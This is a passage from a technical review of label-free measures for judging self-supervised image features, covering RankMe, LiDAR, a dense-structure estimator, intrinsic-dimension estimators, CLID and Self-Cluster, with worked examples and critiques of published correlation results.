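Any two classes that a flat boundary could separate before the change can still be separated after it. The ordinary rank and the limits from both theorems also stay the same. Features that are equally good for an ideal linear probe can therefore have very different effective ranks.

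The defence of RankMe is that real probes are not ideal. Most ways of training a probe favour small weights, so directions with little variance are harder to use, and k-NN depends directly on how far the features extend in each direction. *Exploring the Gap between Collapsed & Whitened Features in Self-Supervised Learning* reshapes the spectrum of a network's features after pretraining, which made better use of scarce labels and improved transfer to other tasks. The spectrum can therefore affect how easily a probe learns, even when it does not affect what the probe could learn in principle. But stretching a direction works the same way whether it encodes an animal's shape or camera noise.

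Some training methods also raise the rank by design. For example, increasing the weight of VICReg's covariance term pushes the embeddings to spread over more directions. A high score may then reflect this weight more than what the network has learned about images, which might be why a weight of 16 looked good by RankMe but did poorly on cars.

The projector can even raise the effective rank above the size of the representation. When Garrido and colleagues gave VICReg a projector with 8,192 outputs, the embeddings reached effective ranks above 2,048, although the projector's input had only 2,048 dimensions. A non-linear network can do this by bending a surface into more dimensions, much as crumpling a flat sheet of paper makes it occupy three. This adds no information about the image, and the team counted any rank above 2,048 as 2,048.

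### High rank without any content

Features can have a high effective rank without depending on what an image shows. Thilak and colleagues note that a random map can have a high effective rank. As an extreme case, if a program gave each of 25,600 photographs its own vector of 2,048 random numbers, the singular values would be nearly equal and RankMe would be about 99% of its maximum.

With 2,000 training images, a linear probe on these vectors could fit any labels perfectly, by Cover's theorem. On new images it would be right only by chance, because their vectors are unrelated to the training vectors. This example violates the assumption that linear probes do not overfit. That assumption may hold well for SimCLR and VICReg models with sensible settings, but RankMe cannot detect when it fails.

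Agrawal and colleagues use a similar thought experiment to explain why a good α does not guarantee good performance. Suppose a well-trained network's features are shuffled so that each image receives another image's vector. The set of vectors is unchanged, and so are α, RankMe and NESum, but the vectors no longer match their images. Any measure that depends only on the set of vectors cannot detect this change.

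Real networks are not shuffled, and a low effective rank is still a useful warning of dimensional collapse. Arputharaj and colleagues suggest that effective rank can reliably detect collapse but is not enough to measure quality, because it counts every high-variance direction, including those that carry no information about the classes.

### Rank counts directions but does not name them

Even among sensible features, effective rank measures only how many directions the features use. In the earlier example of shapes and colours, network A output 3 × shape and 1 × colour, while network B output 1 × shape and 3 × colour. Both have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, so both have a RankMe of 1.75. Network C, which had lost colour, has a RankMe of 1, but so would a network that had kept only colour. The drop from 1.75 to 1 therefore shows that something was lost, but not what.

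A network's features can also lose information about a property of the images while their effective rank rises. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) shows this with artificial images in which three known numbers, two for shape and one for energy, determine the pattern. Kakati trained small vision transformers with LeJEPA, a method that matches two views of an image and pushes the embeddings towards an even, bell-shaped distribution. The two views shared all three numbers and differed only in their random grain. At regular intervals, he measured how well linear probes could read the three numbers from the frozen features.

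In nine of ten runs with the standard settings, the probes' average R² rose, then fell abruptly and never returned to its peak. RankMe, computed on the same features, rose overall. Kakati looked more closely at these nine runs and at four others with a wider projector. In all 13, RankMe was higher at the end than before R² fell. This was partly because RankMe does not subtract the average feature vector, whose share of the spectrum shrank during training. With the average subtracted, RankMe still rose in 11 of the 13.

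The networks had lost one combination of the three numbers, while other combinations remained easy to read. Probes with a hidden layer showed the same drop. In every run that declined, the checkpoint with the highest RankMe came at or after the start of the decline, and its R² was a median of 0.21 lower than the best checkpoint's. The median gap was the same for the last checkpoint.

These runs all used one method, so they fall within the limits that Garrido and colleagues set for RankMe, although they
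 tested it by comparing finished models rather than points within a run. The evidence comes from one kind of artificial image, small networks and a simplified version of LeJEPA, and MAE showed no decline on the same images. The three numbers may still be present in a form that none of the probes could recover. But RankMe rose during the decline, and a developer without the three numbers would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

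Effective rank can also mislead on ordinary photographs. Among I-JEPA models pretrained on ImageNet, selecting by RankMe gave a model with 56.8% accuracy, while the best had 70.6%. Thilak and colleagues designed LiDAR to address this by discounting variation that does not help tell images apart.

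## Separating useful variation from noise: LiDAR and dense features

LiDAR stands for Linear Discriminant Analysis Rank. Linear discriminant analysis is a classical method for finding directions along which labelled classes lie far apart and members of the same class lie close together. Pretraining images have no labels, so Thilak and colleagues treat each photograph as its own class, made up of the altered views that the training method creates from it. A direction counts as useful if different photographs lie far apart along it and views of the same photograph lie close together.

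### Two covariances and their ratio

Take n photographs and make q views of each. Let e be the embedding of a view, μₓ the average embedding of all views of photograph x, and μ the average of all the μₓ. The between-image covariance is

Σ_b = average of (μₓ − μ)(μₓ − μ)ᵀ over all photographs,

and the within-image covariance is

Σ_w = average of (e − μₓ)(e − μₓ)ᵀ over all views of all photographs, plus δI,

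where I is the identity matrix and δ is a tiny constant that keeps Σ_w invertible. LiDAR combines the two:

Σ_lidar = Σ_w^(−1/2) Σ_b Σ_w^(−1/2).

Multiplying by Σ_w^(−1/2) rescales the space so that the views of a photograph scatter equally in every direction. The eigenvalues λ of Σ_lidar then give the between-image variance in units of within-image variance. LiDAR is the effective rank of these eigenvalues, computed using RankMe's formula with λ in place of σ.

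For example, suppose the embeddings have two uncorrelated directions:

| | Direction 1 | Direction 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Between-image variance | 9 | 1 |
| Within-image variance | 1 | 9 |
| Total variance over all views | 10 | 10 |
| Between-image ÷ within-image | 9 | 1/9 |

RankMe, computed over all the views, depends only on the total variance in each direction. The two totals are equal, so RankMe is 2. LiDAR depends on the last row, where the shares are 81/82 and 1/82, so it is about 1.07. By this measure, the embeddings have little more than one useful direction.

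If we add a third direction that contains only random noise, drawn afresh for every view with a variance of 10, RankMe rises to 3, but LiDAR stays at 1.07 because the new direction's ratio is zero. Thilak and colleagues proved more generally that independent noise cannot raise LiDAR noticeably as long as δ is small.

### Stretching no longer changes the score

A simple linear map can change RankMe without affecting what a linear probe can compute. LiDAR doesn't have this problem if δ is zero. Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix A turns Σ_b into AΣ_bAᵀ and Σ_w into AΣ_wAᵀ. The eigenvalues of Σ_lidar are the same as those of Σ_w⁻¹Σ_b, and after the change this product is

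(AΣ_wAᵀ)⁻¹(AΣ_bAᵀ) = (Aᵀ)⁻¹(Σ_w⁻¹Σ_b)Aᵀ,

which has the same eigenvalues as before. In the two-direction example, stretching direction 2 by a factor of 3 multiplies both of its variances by 9. The ratio is still 1/9 and LiDAR is still 1.07, while RankMe falls from 2 to 1.75. With a positive δ, the result holds only approximately, and it fails for directions that shrink so much that δ exceeds their within-image variance.

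However, LiDAR depends only on how even the ratios are, not how large they are. Ratios of 9 and 9 give a score of 2, and so do ratios of 0.01 and 0.01, although in the second case the views of one photograph scatter far more than the photographs do. A network could also get a high score by memorising its training photographs and giving all views of each one the same random vector, because LiDAR only removes noise that changes from view to view.

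### How well LiDAR tracks linear probes

Thilak and colleagues compared LiDAR with RankMe on five training methods. One was data2vec, which predicts the features of hidden patches, much like I-JEPA. For these two methods, the "views" are copies of a photograph with different parts hidden. The researchers also tested augmented RankMe, which uses altered views instead of the original photographs. The table gives Kendall's tau between each measure and linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet.

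| Method and search | RankMe | Augmented RankMe | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, grid search | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| I-JEPA, random search | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| data2vec, grid search | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR, random search | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VICReg, grid search | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

A grid search changes one setting at a time, and a random search draws all of them at once. The I-JEPA and data2vec figures are for the student network. They include many checkpoints from each training run, so they partly measure whether a score follows training progress, which is easier than ranking finished models. The VICReg figures don't have this problem, because they compare 32 models at the end of training.

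For VICReg, the team also compared the same 32 settings at earlier stages. After 20 passes through ImageNet, Spearman's rho with accuracy was 0.61 for RankMe and 0.70 for LiDAR. After 100 passes, it had fallen to 0.32 for RankMe and risen to 0.92 for LiDAR. RankMe was thus least informative for the finished models, which are the ones a developer has to choose between. (Both scores came from representations here, whereas Garrido and colleagues designed RankMe for embeddings, so the comparison may be a little unfair to RankMe.)

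Selecting checkpoints with LiDAR also gave better models than selecting them with RankMe. In the I-JEPA grid search, the checkpoint selected with LiDAR had 67.9% accuracy, compared with 56.8% for the one selected with RankMe and 70.6% for the best checkpoint. For data2vec, LiDAR's checkpoint reached 59.4%, RankMe's 48.7% and the best 60.4%.

Much of LiDAR's advantage may come from using altered views. In the I-JEPA grid search, augmented RankMe picked a checkpoint with the same accuracy as LiDAR's choice, 67.9%. In the random search, it had the highest correlation of all, but the checkpoint it picked had an accuracy of only 53.4%, compared with 61.2% for LiDAR's choice and 69.0% for the best checkpoint. A score can have a high tau and still rank a poor checkpoint first, because tau counts every pair of checkpoints equally.

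The best checkpoint for ImageNet was not always the best for other tasks. Thilak and colleagues trained linear probes for the selected I-JEPA models on five other datasets, including satellite images, food and scenes. In the random search, the model with the highest ImageNet accuracy averaged 74.9% on these datasets, while the model selected using LiDAR averaged 76.2%. This is some evidence for selecting models without labels, though all five tasks were classification.

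LiDAR takes more compute than RankMe because it needs many views of each photograph. For I-JEPA, LiDAR used 1,000 photographs with 50 views each, and computing the features took 97 seconds on one GPU. RankMe needed 11 seconds for 10,000 photographs. Both times are negligible compared with pretraining. The LiDAR score also can't exceed the number of photographs, so longer feature vectors need more of them. For VICReg, LiDAR used 10,000 photographs with ten views each.

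### Choices that LiDAR leaves open

How well LiDAR works depends on which vectors a developer measures. With VICReg, it worked well on the representations, but on high-dimensional embeddings its correlation with accuracy was sometimes negative. With I-JEPA, the student's output gave much better correlations than the teacher's in the grid search. In the random search, however, measuring the teacher's output led to a model with 66.9% accuracy, compared with 61.2% for the student's. Thilak and colleagues could see which option worked because they had ImageNet's labels, but a developer with unlabelled microscope images would have to guess.

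The alterations matter even more, because they determine what counts as noise. Suppose direction 1 in the earlier example encodes shape and direction 2 encodes colour. If the alterations distort colour heavily, the views scatter widely along direction 2, and LiDAR is 1.07. If the views are only crops, their colours hardly change, and the within-image variance along direction 2 might be 0.1 instead of 9. The ratios are then 9 and 10, and LiDAR is almost 2 for the same network. The lower score is misleading for a task that depends on colour, such as sorting ripe fruit from unripe.

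LiDAR can also count too much variation as useful. Two crops of a cow in a field usually both contain grass, so grass adds to the between-image variance, as the cow does. The random number that Chen, Luo and Li added to both views of an image also adds to it, even though it ruined SimCLR's features. LiDAR uses the training task's definition of "useful", so it can't show that the task rewarded the wrong thing.

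Thilak and colleagues advise against comparing LiDAR scores across methods because each method makes its views differently. They tested LiDAR only against linear probes that classify whole images, so it is unclear whether it also measures the quality of features for individual patches.

### Patch features that get worse during training

DINOv3's patch features deteriorated late in training while its ImageNet accuracy kept rising. In *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in smaller models. They trained models with 16 methods, most of them for 800 passes through ImageNet, and regularly tested the frozen patch features with a linear probe for segmentation. On four datasets, performance generally peaked before the end of training. It also fell on depth estimation and on following objects through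 videos.

Overfitting to ImageNet doesn't seem to be the cause. DINO's score still fell from a peak of 36.3 mIoU to 32.3 when it was trained and tested on the same dataset, COCO. Fine-tuning the backbone made the declines smaller but did not remove them.

The size of the loss varied greatly between methods. On Pascal VOC, MoCo v3 ended at 5.9 mIoU after reaching at least 42.0, which looks more like a failed run than a gradual decline. SimSiam, VICReg and several other methods lost less than one point. Comparing the last of many noisy measurements with the best of them is bound to produce some gap of that size, so the evidence that all 16 methods share one phenomenon is weaker than the evidence for large losses in a few.

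### An estimator for dense features

To find a good checkpoint without labels, Dai and colleagues built the Dense representation Structure Estimator. They abbreviate it to DSE, but Arputharaj and colleagues use the same letters for diffusion spectral entropy, an unrelated measure from other researchers. The structure estimator is

score = M_inter − M_intra + λM_dim.

The first two terms measure how well the patch vectors separate into groups, and the last measures how many directions they occupy. The calculation has four steps:

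1. Sort the patch vectors into clusters with k-means, using about three clusters per image. The clusters stand in for the unknown classes.
2. Measure the distance from each patch vector to the nearest centre of another cluster. M_inter is the average.
3. Within each cluster, add up the standard deviations along all perpendicular directions. M_intra is the average of these sums over the clusters.
4. Take patch vectors from different images and compute their effective rank, which gives M_dim.

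The weight λ is the standard deviation of M_inter − M_intra across all the checkpoints, divided by that of M_dim. It puts the two parts on the same scale, but it also makes each checkpoint's score depend on which others are in the comparison.

K-means assigns every patch vector to its nearest centre, so if step 3 measured how far each vector lies from its own centre, every network would appear to separate its clusters perfectly. The sum in step 3 avoids this, but it exaggerates the size of a cluster that spreads in many directions. For a cluster with a standard deviation of 1 along each of four directions, a typical vector lies about 2 from the centre, while the sum is 4.

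Dai and colleagues derived the separability terms from an upper bound on the error of a simple classifier that assigns each patch to the class with the nearest centre. Errors are rare if most patches are further from the centres of other classes than their own class's radius plus a margin. A second bound falls exponentially as the number of feature dimensions d grows, but only if the distance between class centres exceeds a threshold that grows with √d, so adding dimensions alone does not guarantee fewer errors. As with RankMe, using effective rank in place of d needs experimental support.

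### What the estimator predicts

Dai and colleagues measured Kendall's tau between each score and segmentation performance across the checkpoints of a run, then averaged over methods and datasets. The "patch features" column shows the older measures computed on individual patches instead of whole images.

| Measure | Image features | Patch features |
|---|---|---|
| α-ReQ | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| RankMe | −0.08 | 0.24 |
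| LiDAR | −0.30 | 0.33 |
| Structure estimator | not tested on segmentation | 0.57 |

LiDAR's negative result is consistent with its success with linear probes. If classification improves while segmentation gets worse, a score that tracks classification must rise as segmentation falls. On patch features, LiDAR was again the best of the three older measures. The structure estimator's combination of separability and effective rank predicted better than either alone, with a tau of 0.39 for separability and 0.24 for effective rank.

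The average of 0.57 hides large differences between methods. On Pascal VOC, moreover, tau was a poor guide to how much the estimator helped:

| Method | Kendall's tau | Final checkpoint (mIoU) | Selected checkpoint (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwAV | 0.91 | 55.6 | 56.0 |
| VICReg | 0.75 | 52.7 | 53.0 |
| MoCo v3 | 0.58 | 5.9 | 42.0 |
| MAE | 0.44 | 47.9 | 48.9 |
| I-JEPA | 0.38 | 52.6 | 59.3 |
| DINO | 0.07 | 45.8 | 56.3 |

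Selecting an earlier checkpoint could improve SwAV very little because its final checkpoint was already close to its best. For DINO, the estimator ranked checkpoints barely better than chance, but the one it selected still scored 10.5 points higher than the last.

Choosing checkpoints with the estimator improved segmentation by an average of 3.0 mIoU across all methods and datasets. Choosing with labels improved it by 3.6, while choosing by training loss lowered it by 1.0. Without MoCo v3, the estimator's average gain drops to about 2.0. Half of the individual gains, counting all methods, are 0.7 points or less. The estimator also returns up to three candidate checkpoints, so choosing one requires labels or another rule. However, running the estimator takes only about a hundredth of the computing time of a labelled test.

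For depth estimation, tau was lower, at 0.07 for DINO, 0.11 for MAE and 0.19 for I-JEPA. Dai and colleagues suggest that separate classes matter less for depth. This makes sense, since a floor is one class but its patches lie at many distances. The clusters are also unnamed, so we can't tell from the score alone whether they correspond to animals and sky or to bright and dark patches.

### From a falling score to a cause

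Splitting the score into its parts suggests what went wrong. In MoCo v3, the effective rank of the patch vectors collapsed, whereas in DINO the clusters became harder to separate. To test this diagnosis, Dai and colleagues continued training with the score, or one part of it, added to the objective. Rewarding effective rank alone raised MoCo v3 from 49.1 to 52.3 mIoU on Pascal VOC, but raised DINO only from 56.6 to 56.9. Rewarding separability alone raised DINO to 57.4 and made MoCo v3 collapse. This is better evidence than a correlation because the experiment changed the supposed cause and measured the effect.

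It still doesn't explain why the clusters in DINO-style models become harder to separate. In *CODI*, Dai and colleagues propose that the class token is partly responsible. It collects information from the patches by attention, as a weighted average with weights π that add up to 1. If g is the gradient of the image-level loss at the class token, the gradient that reaches the content vector of patch i by this route is

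πᵢ g.

In DINOv2-style training, the class token attended mostly to a few informative patches, such as an animal's eyes. A patch with 0.1% of the attention gets a hundredth of the gradient through the class token that a patch with 10% gets. A segmentation probe made more errors on patches with less attention, but patches also receive gradient from other sources, including the masked-patch loss, and those with little attention may simply be harder to label. As a remedy, *CODI* tests mixing 10% of the teacher's class-token output into the target for each masked patch. This improved both dense and image-level results over DINOv2 under matched training.

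### How researchers used these scores in 2026

DINOv3's repair requires an earlier checkpoint, and Dai and colleagues suggested in 2025 that their estimator could choose it. *HERO* uses its teacher at 200,000 steps for the same repair.

Effective rank has become a common check for collapse, usually alongside other evidence. *UWM-JEPA* (2026), which describes a network that predicts changes in its surroundings, rejects training loss as a sign of collapse and reports effective rank and a linear probe's R² on held-out data. *AFFMAE* (2026) tracks effective rank through the layers of a masked autoencoder for microscope images. Only plots of the features showed what had gone wrong in the deepest layers, where the patch vectors formed a regular grid and seemed to encode mainly their positions.

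Almpanakis and Kreshuk (2026) used both RankMe and LiDAR to compare their training method, *IConE*, with others on medical images. IConE is for cases where memory allows only a few images per batch. It stores a learned vector for every training image, pushes these vectors apart, and trains the backbone to match them. With batches of 1 to 64 images, IConE scored far higher than the other methods on both measures.

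This design partly favors a high LiDAR score because its loss, like LiDAR, rewards giving each image a distinct representation. The comparison also ranks different methods, which goes beyond the limit that Thilak and colleagues set. For two-dimensional images, VICReg had the best linear-probe accuracy at the larger batch sizes, even though IConE still had higher RankMe and LiDAR scores.

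## Local dimension, clustering and a test on 260 models

RankMe and LiDAR count straight directions in feature space. If the features lie on a curved surface, that count can be much higher than the number of ways in which they vary. The intrinsic dimension of a set of features is the number of coordinates needed to describe that surface locally. A coiled wire, for instance, extends in three directions but has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the distance along the wire is enough to locate any point on it.

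### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

Facco and colleagues introduced the most common estimator, TwoNN, in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018). For each image, it takes the distance r₁ from the image's feature vector to the nearest other vector and the distance r₂ to the second nearest, and computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as the d-th power of its radius. If the vectors are scattered at random with roughly constant density nearby, the probability that μ exceeds a value x is therefore

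P(μ > x) = x^(−d).

On a line, a point's second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as its nearest in half of cases, but in ten dimensions this happens only about once in a thousand. The density of the points doesn't affect these frequencies, because it changes both distances by the same factor.

For N images, the log-likelihood of the ratios is N ln d − (d + 1) Σ ln μᵢ. It is highest when

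d = N / Σ ln μᵢ.

Ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2 have logarithms that add up to 1.38, so the estimate is 4/1.38, or about 2.9.

*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ranks TwoNN among the best of the methods that treat the surface as locally flat. However, Arputharaj and colleagues note that its estimates are somewhat too low when the true dimension is above 20. Noise can also raise the estimate. If the wire has some thickness and the sample is dense, a point's two nearest neighbours lie within that thickness, and the wire looks three-dimensional. In *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2021), Denti, Doimo and colleagues developed versions of TwoNN that use more distant neighbours and cope better with noise.

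TwoNN can also fail on evenly spaced data. *IdEst* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) places up to 200 points evenly along a helix. Almost every point then has its two nearest neighbours at the same distance, so μ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the estimate goes to infinity although the true dimension is 1. Features of real photographs are not spaced this evenly, but many training losses push the features of different images apart, which violates TwoNN's assumption that their positions are independent.

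IdEst instead estimates dimension from the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. For n random points from a d-dimensional shape, the tree's length grows roughly as n^((d−1)/d). It hardly grows on a wire once the points cover it, but grows as √n on a flat sheet. If m is the slope of log length against log n, the dimension is 1/(1 − m). This gives the correct dimension for the helix.

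### Low dimension and high rank together

Features can have a low intrinsic dimension and a high effective rank at the same time. Suppose a network outputs

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t),

where t is an angle that varies evenly from 0 to 2π across the images. Each of the 100 coordinates averages zero and has a variance of ½, and no two are correlated. All 100 singular values are therefore equal and the effective rank is 100. But t alone determines the whole vector, so the intrinsic dimension is 1.

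This combination can suit a linear probe very well. With only cos t and sin t, the features form a circle, which a straight line can cut into at most two arcs. With all 100 coordinates, the high rank lets a linear probe cut the same loop into as many as 100 arcs with alternating labels.

Low dimension should help because it reduces the number of labelled examples the probe needs. Mordacq and colleagues cite a theorem for classifiers that fit their N training examples perfectly, in which a bound on the test error shrinks as N^(−1/d), where d is the dimension. Halving the bound takes 2^d times as many examples, or 32 times as many for d = 5 and about a million times as many for d = 20. As with RankMe's theorems, a smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller error.

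Mordacq and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension fell as RankMe rose during DINO training. Across the 33 pretrained models they also compared, including some trained on captioned images, Spearman's rho with ImageNet linear-probe accuracy was −0.74 for IdEst and 0.49 for RankMe. Kendall's tau for IdEst was −0.55, so the model with the lower dimension was more accurate in about 78% of pairs.

They then used each measure to choose among models trained with different settings. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of the chosen models.

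| Method | Range of candidates (%) | RankMe (%) | LiDAR (%) | IdEst (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | 37.5–69.1 | 69.1 | 65.0 | 65.5 |
| DINO, small ViT | 48.4–69.1 | 63.6 | 65.5 | 65.5 |
| I-JEPA, medium ViT | 49.0–66.5 | 61.9 | 63.4 | 66.4 |

IdEst did well on I-JEPA, where RankMe had done poorly in earlier tests too, and it never selected a terrible model here. But it selected some poor ones in narrower comparisons. When only VICReg's learning rate varied, it selected a model with 62.3% accuracy from candidates that ranged from 62.2% to 66.5%.

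A low intrinsic dimension doesn't guarantee useful features. If a backbone's features depended only on an image's average brightness, their dimension would be 1, and they would be nearly useless for recognising objects. The dimension also doesn't show which properties of an image the features encode. Suppose a set of images varies only in an object's height, horizontal position, size and hue. Features that keep all four properties have a dimension of 4. If the estimate is 3, the features may have lost one of the properties, but the estimate doesn't show which.

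### CLID and the case for a higher dimension

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Using Representation Expressiveness and Learnability to Evaluate Self-Supervised Learning Methods*, treat a high intrinsic dimension as an advantage. They reason that features that distinguish more kinds of things need more coordinates. Since random noise also has a high dimension, they combine it with a second quantity, cluster learnability:

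1. Sort the feature vectors into clusters with k-means. The number of clusters is the square root of the number of images.
2. Use the cluster numbers as labels, and predict each held-out image's label from its nearest neighbour in the other part of the data.
3. Cluster learnability is the share of correct predictions.

CLID is the sum of cluster learnability and intrinsic dimension, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the models being compared, so a model's score depends on which other models are included. A program that gave every photograph its own random vector would score high on RankMe and intrinsic dimension, but its clusters would be hard to predict.

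Lu and colleagues tested 28 self-supervised models pretrained on ImageNet. Kendall's tau with k-NN accuracy was 0.09 for intrinsic dimension, 0.44 for cluster learnability and 0.75 for CLID. On seven other classification datasets, CLID's average tau was 0.70, almost the same as the 0.71 for ImageNet accuracy, which needs labels. CLID and the k-NN test both use nearest neighbours, which may explain part of the ImageNet result.

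So intrinsic dimension was almost unrelated to accuracy among these 28 models but clearly related to it among the 33 in *IdEst*. The *IdEst* models range from a ResNet-50 to a DINOv3 model with seven billion parameters, and some were trained on far more images. The results may also differ because a network can reach a low dimension either by discarding irrelevant variation or by losing something useful. CLID is meant to distinguish these cases, which intrinsic dimension alone can't do.

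### Self-Cluster and diffusion spectral entropy

Self-Cluster, which Tsitsulin and colleagues introduced, compares every pair of images. Scale each feature vector to length 1, and let W be the table with one row for each of N images and one column for each of d coordinates. The squared Frobenius norm ‖WWᵀ‖² is the sum of the squared cosine similarities of all pairs, including each image with itself. If the vectors are spread evenly over a sphere, its expected value is E = N + N(N − 1)/d, and its maximum is N². The score is

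Self-Cluster = (‖WWᵀ‖² − E) / (N² − E).

(Tsitsulin and colleagues print the norm without the square, but the expected value and maximum they give belong to the squared norm.) If c is the average squared cosine between two different images, this simplifies to

Self-Cluster = (c − 1/d) / (1 − 1/d).

The score is about 0 for evenly spread features and 1 if all images have the same vector. But its name is misleading. Suppose 1,000 equally common classes form tight clusters along 1,000 perpendicular directions. One pair in a thousand then has a cosine of 1 and the rest have a cosine of 0, so c is 0.001, which equals 1/d. The score is therefore 0, although the features are perfectly clustered. If there are instead two classes that point in exactly opposite directions, every squared cosine is 1 and so is the score, although a linear probe could separate the classes without error.

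Self-Cluster measures how unevenly the features are spread across the available directions. ‖WWᵀ‖² is the sum of the fourth powers of W's singular values, so the score, like RankMe, depends only on the spectrum. Shuffling the feature vectors among the images would not change it.

Diffusion spectral entropy, from Liao and colleagues, also starts from pairs. It converts the distance between the vectors xᵢ and xⱼ into a similarity,

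Gᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2s²),

where s sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. It then divides Gᵢⱼ by √(gᵢgⱼ), where gᵢ is the sum of row i, to reduce the effect of crowded regions. The score is the entropy of the resulting table's eigenvalues, after scaling them to add up to 1. A high value means that the images are spread out, and a low value means that a few large groups dominate.

*Exploring the Manifold of Neural Networks Using Diffusion Geometry* (2024) tested diffusion spectral entropy on three groups of 200 small image classifiers trained with labels. The networks in each group had the same architecture and starting weights but different training settings. In all three groups, the entropy rose with test accuracy.

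### The test on 260 models

Arputharaj and colleagues computed these measures for 260 backbones, of which 209 had learned from labels, 32 were self-supervised and 19 combined the two. They compared the measures with the accuracy of a linear probe, fitted by least squares, on six classification datasets. The values in the table are Spearman's rho. A negative value for intrinsic dimension means that models with lower dimension tended to be more accurate, and "ns" marks correlations that were not statistically significant.

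| Dataset | Dimension, all models | RankMe, all models | Dimension, self-supervised | RankMe, self-supervised | Self-Cluster, self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | −0.60 | 0.24 | −0.69 | 0.23 (ns) | −0.81 |
| ImageNet (objects) | −0.63 | 0.22 | −0.46 | 0.33 (ns) | −0.73 |
| Food-101 | −0.37 | 0.38 | −0.73 | 0.15 (ns) | −0.91 |
| Flowers-102 | −0.76 | 0.09 (ns) | −0.88 | −0.18 (ns) | −0.89 |
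| Places-365 (scenes) | −0.18 | 0.46 | −0.52 | 0.41 | −0.63 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | −0.21 | 0.42 | 0.28 (ns) | 0.62 | −0.25 (ns) |

Arputharaj and colleagues conclude that intrinsic dimension is the most reliable measure. When they pooled the models, it was the only one with a significant correlation in the same direction on all six datasets. But RankMe had a clearly stronger correlation on scenes and satellite images, so the ranking of the measures depends on the task. Among the self-supervised models, Self-Cluster had a stronger correlation than intrinsic dimension on the first five datasets.

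Diffusion spectral entropy gave almost the same results as Self-Cluster with the sign reversed, with correlations between −0.998 and −0.999 across the six datasets. This is largely because s was set to 10. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so every similarity lay between 0.98 and 1, and the table of similarities contained little information about local neighbourhoods. A smaller s might have given a different result. The study also left out CLID on the grounds that it needs labels, but CLID's only labels are the cluster numbers from k-means.

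### What pooling hides

RankMe seems to track accuracy much better within a single architecture. Arputharaj and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for four architectures, for a total of 24 combinations of architecture and dataset. RankMe had a significant positive correlation with accuracy in 23 of them, ranging from 0.36 to 0.94. Intrinsic dimension correlated significantly with accuracy in 16.

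Made-up numbers for two architectures show how pooling can hide such a pattern:

| Network | RankMe | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wide, small | 800 | 70 |
| Wide, medium | 1,000 | 72 |
| Wide, large | 1,200 | 74 |
| Narrow, small | 300 | 78 |
| Narrow, medium | 350 | 80 |
| Narrow, large | 400 | 82 |

Within each architecture, accuracy rises with RankMe (rho = 1). But across all six networks, rho is −0.54, because the wide architecture has higher RankMe values and lower accuracy.

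When the architecture is fixed, RankMe's correlation with accuracy may mostly reflect network size. RankMe can't exceed the number of features, and the larger networks within an architecture usually have more features and are more accurate. When Arputharaj and colleagues instead grouped the models by number of features, the correlation was significantly positive in only three of 24 cases and significantly negative in two.

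Intrinsic dimension was more consistently related to accuracy. When the models were grouped by number of features, lower dimension went with higher accuracy in 16 of 24 cases, and the reverse was true in one. After correcting for the number of parameters, the correlation remained significant on every dataset except Places-365, where it fell to −0.02.

Differences in width also affect the self-supervised group, where RankMe had significant correlations on only two of the six datasets. Dividing RankMe by the number of features produced significant correlations on three, including CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but the correlation on satellite images was no longer significant.

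### A correlation that came from the probe

The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest one above zero:

κ = σ₁ / σₙ.

Tsitsulin and colleagues proposed κ as a measure of stability. If it is large, some directions have very little variance, and a small change in the data can greatly change the weights of a linear probe fitted by least squares.

In the pooled comparison, κ correlated significantly with accuracy on four datasets. Arputharaj and colleagues then replaced the least-squares probe with k-NN, using one neighbour. The correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.04 on CIFAR-100, from 0.27 to 0.02 on Food-101, from 0.37 to 0.04 on Places-365 and from 0.55 to 0.33 on EuroSAT. They conclude that most of κ's apparent success was an artefact of the probe.

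The comparison supports this, since the features were the same both times. It doesn't explain why a high κ went with *better* accuracy, when in theory it should make the fit less stable. One possible reason is that least squares can amplify directions with little variance, which barely affect k-NN.

Self-Cluster changed in the opposite way. Its pooled correlations were weak with the least-squares probe but ranged from −0.36 to −0.60 with k-NN, which also depends on distances between images. Intrinsic dimension gave similar results with both probes.

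### How far the results apply

The self-supervised group has only 32 models, and not all of them are independent or purely self-supervised. It includes DINOv2 models of the same size from two repositories, and at least three models that were later fine-tuned on ImageNet. The bootstrap used to test significance groups related models together, which helps with the lack of independence but not with the fine-tuning.

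RankMe was designed to compare embeddings from one training method, but the test applies it to representations from many. The results therefore show how RankMe performs for someone choosing among public models, not how it performs in its intended use. All the tasks were classification, so the test doesn't show whether a low intrinsic dimension helps with segmentation or depth estimation. Features that discard position might have a lower dimension but do worse on a task that needs an object's exact position.

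### The circularity objection

Every test in this section judges a label-free measure by how well it agrees with accuracy. This is a problem for anyone who wants the measure to reveal what accuracy misses.

Repairing DINOv3's patch features improved segmentation but slightly lowered ImageNet accuracy. A measure that agreed perfectly with ImageNet accuracy would rank the repaired network below the unrepaired one. A measure that detected the improvement would rank it higher, which would count as an error in a study that judges measures by ImageNet accuracy. Such a study therefore can't show that a measure detects anything more than accuracy does, because a measure that agrees with accuracy only reproduces its ranking, and one that disagrees may just be a bad measure.

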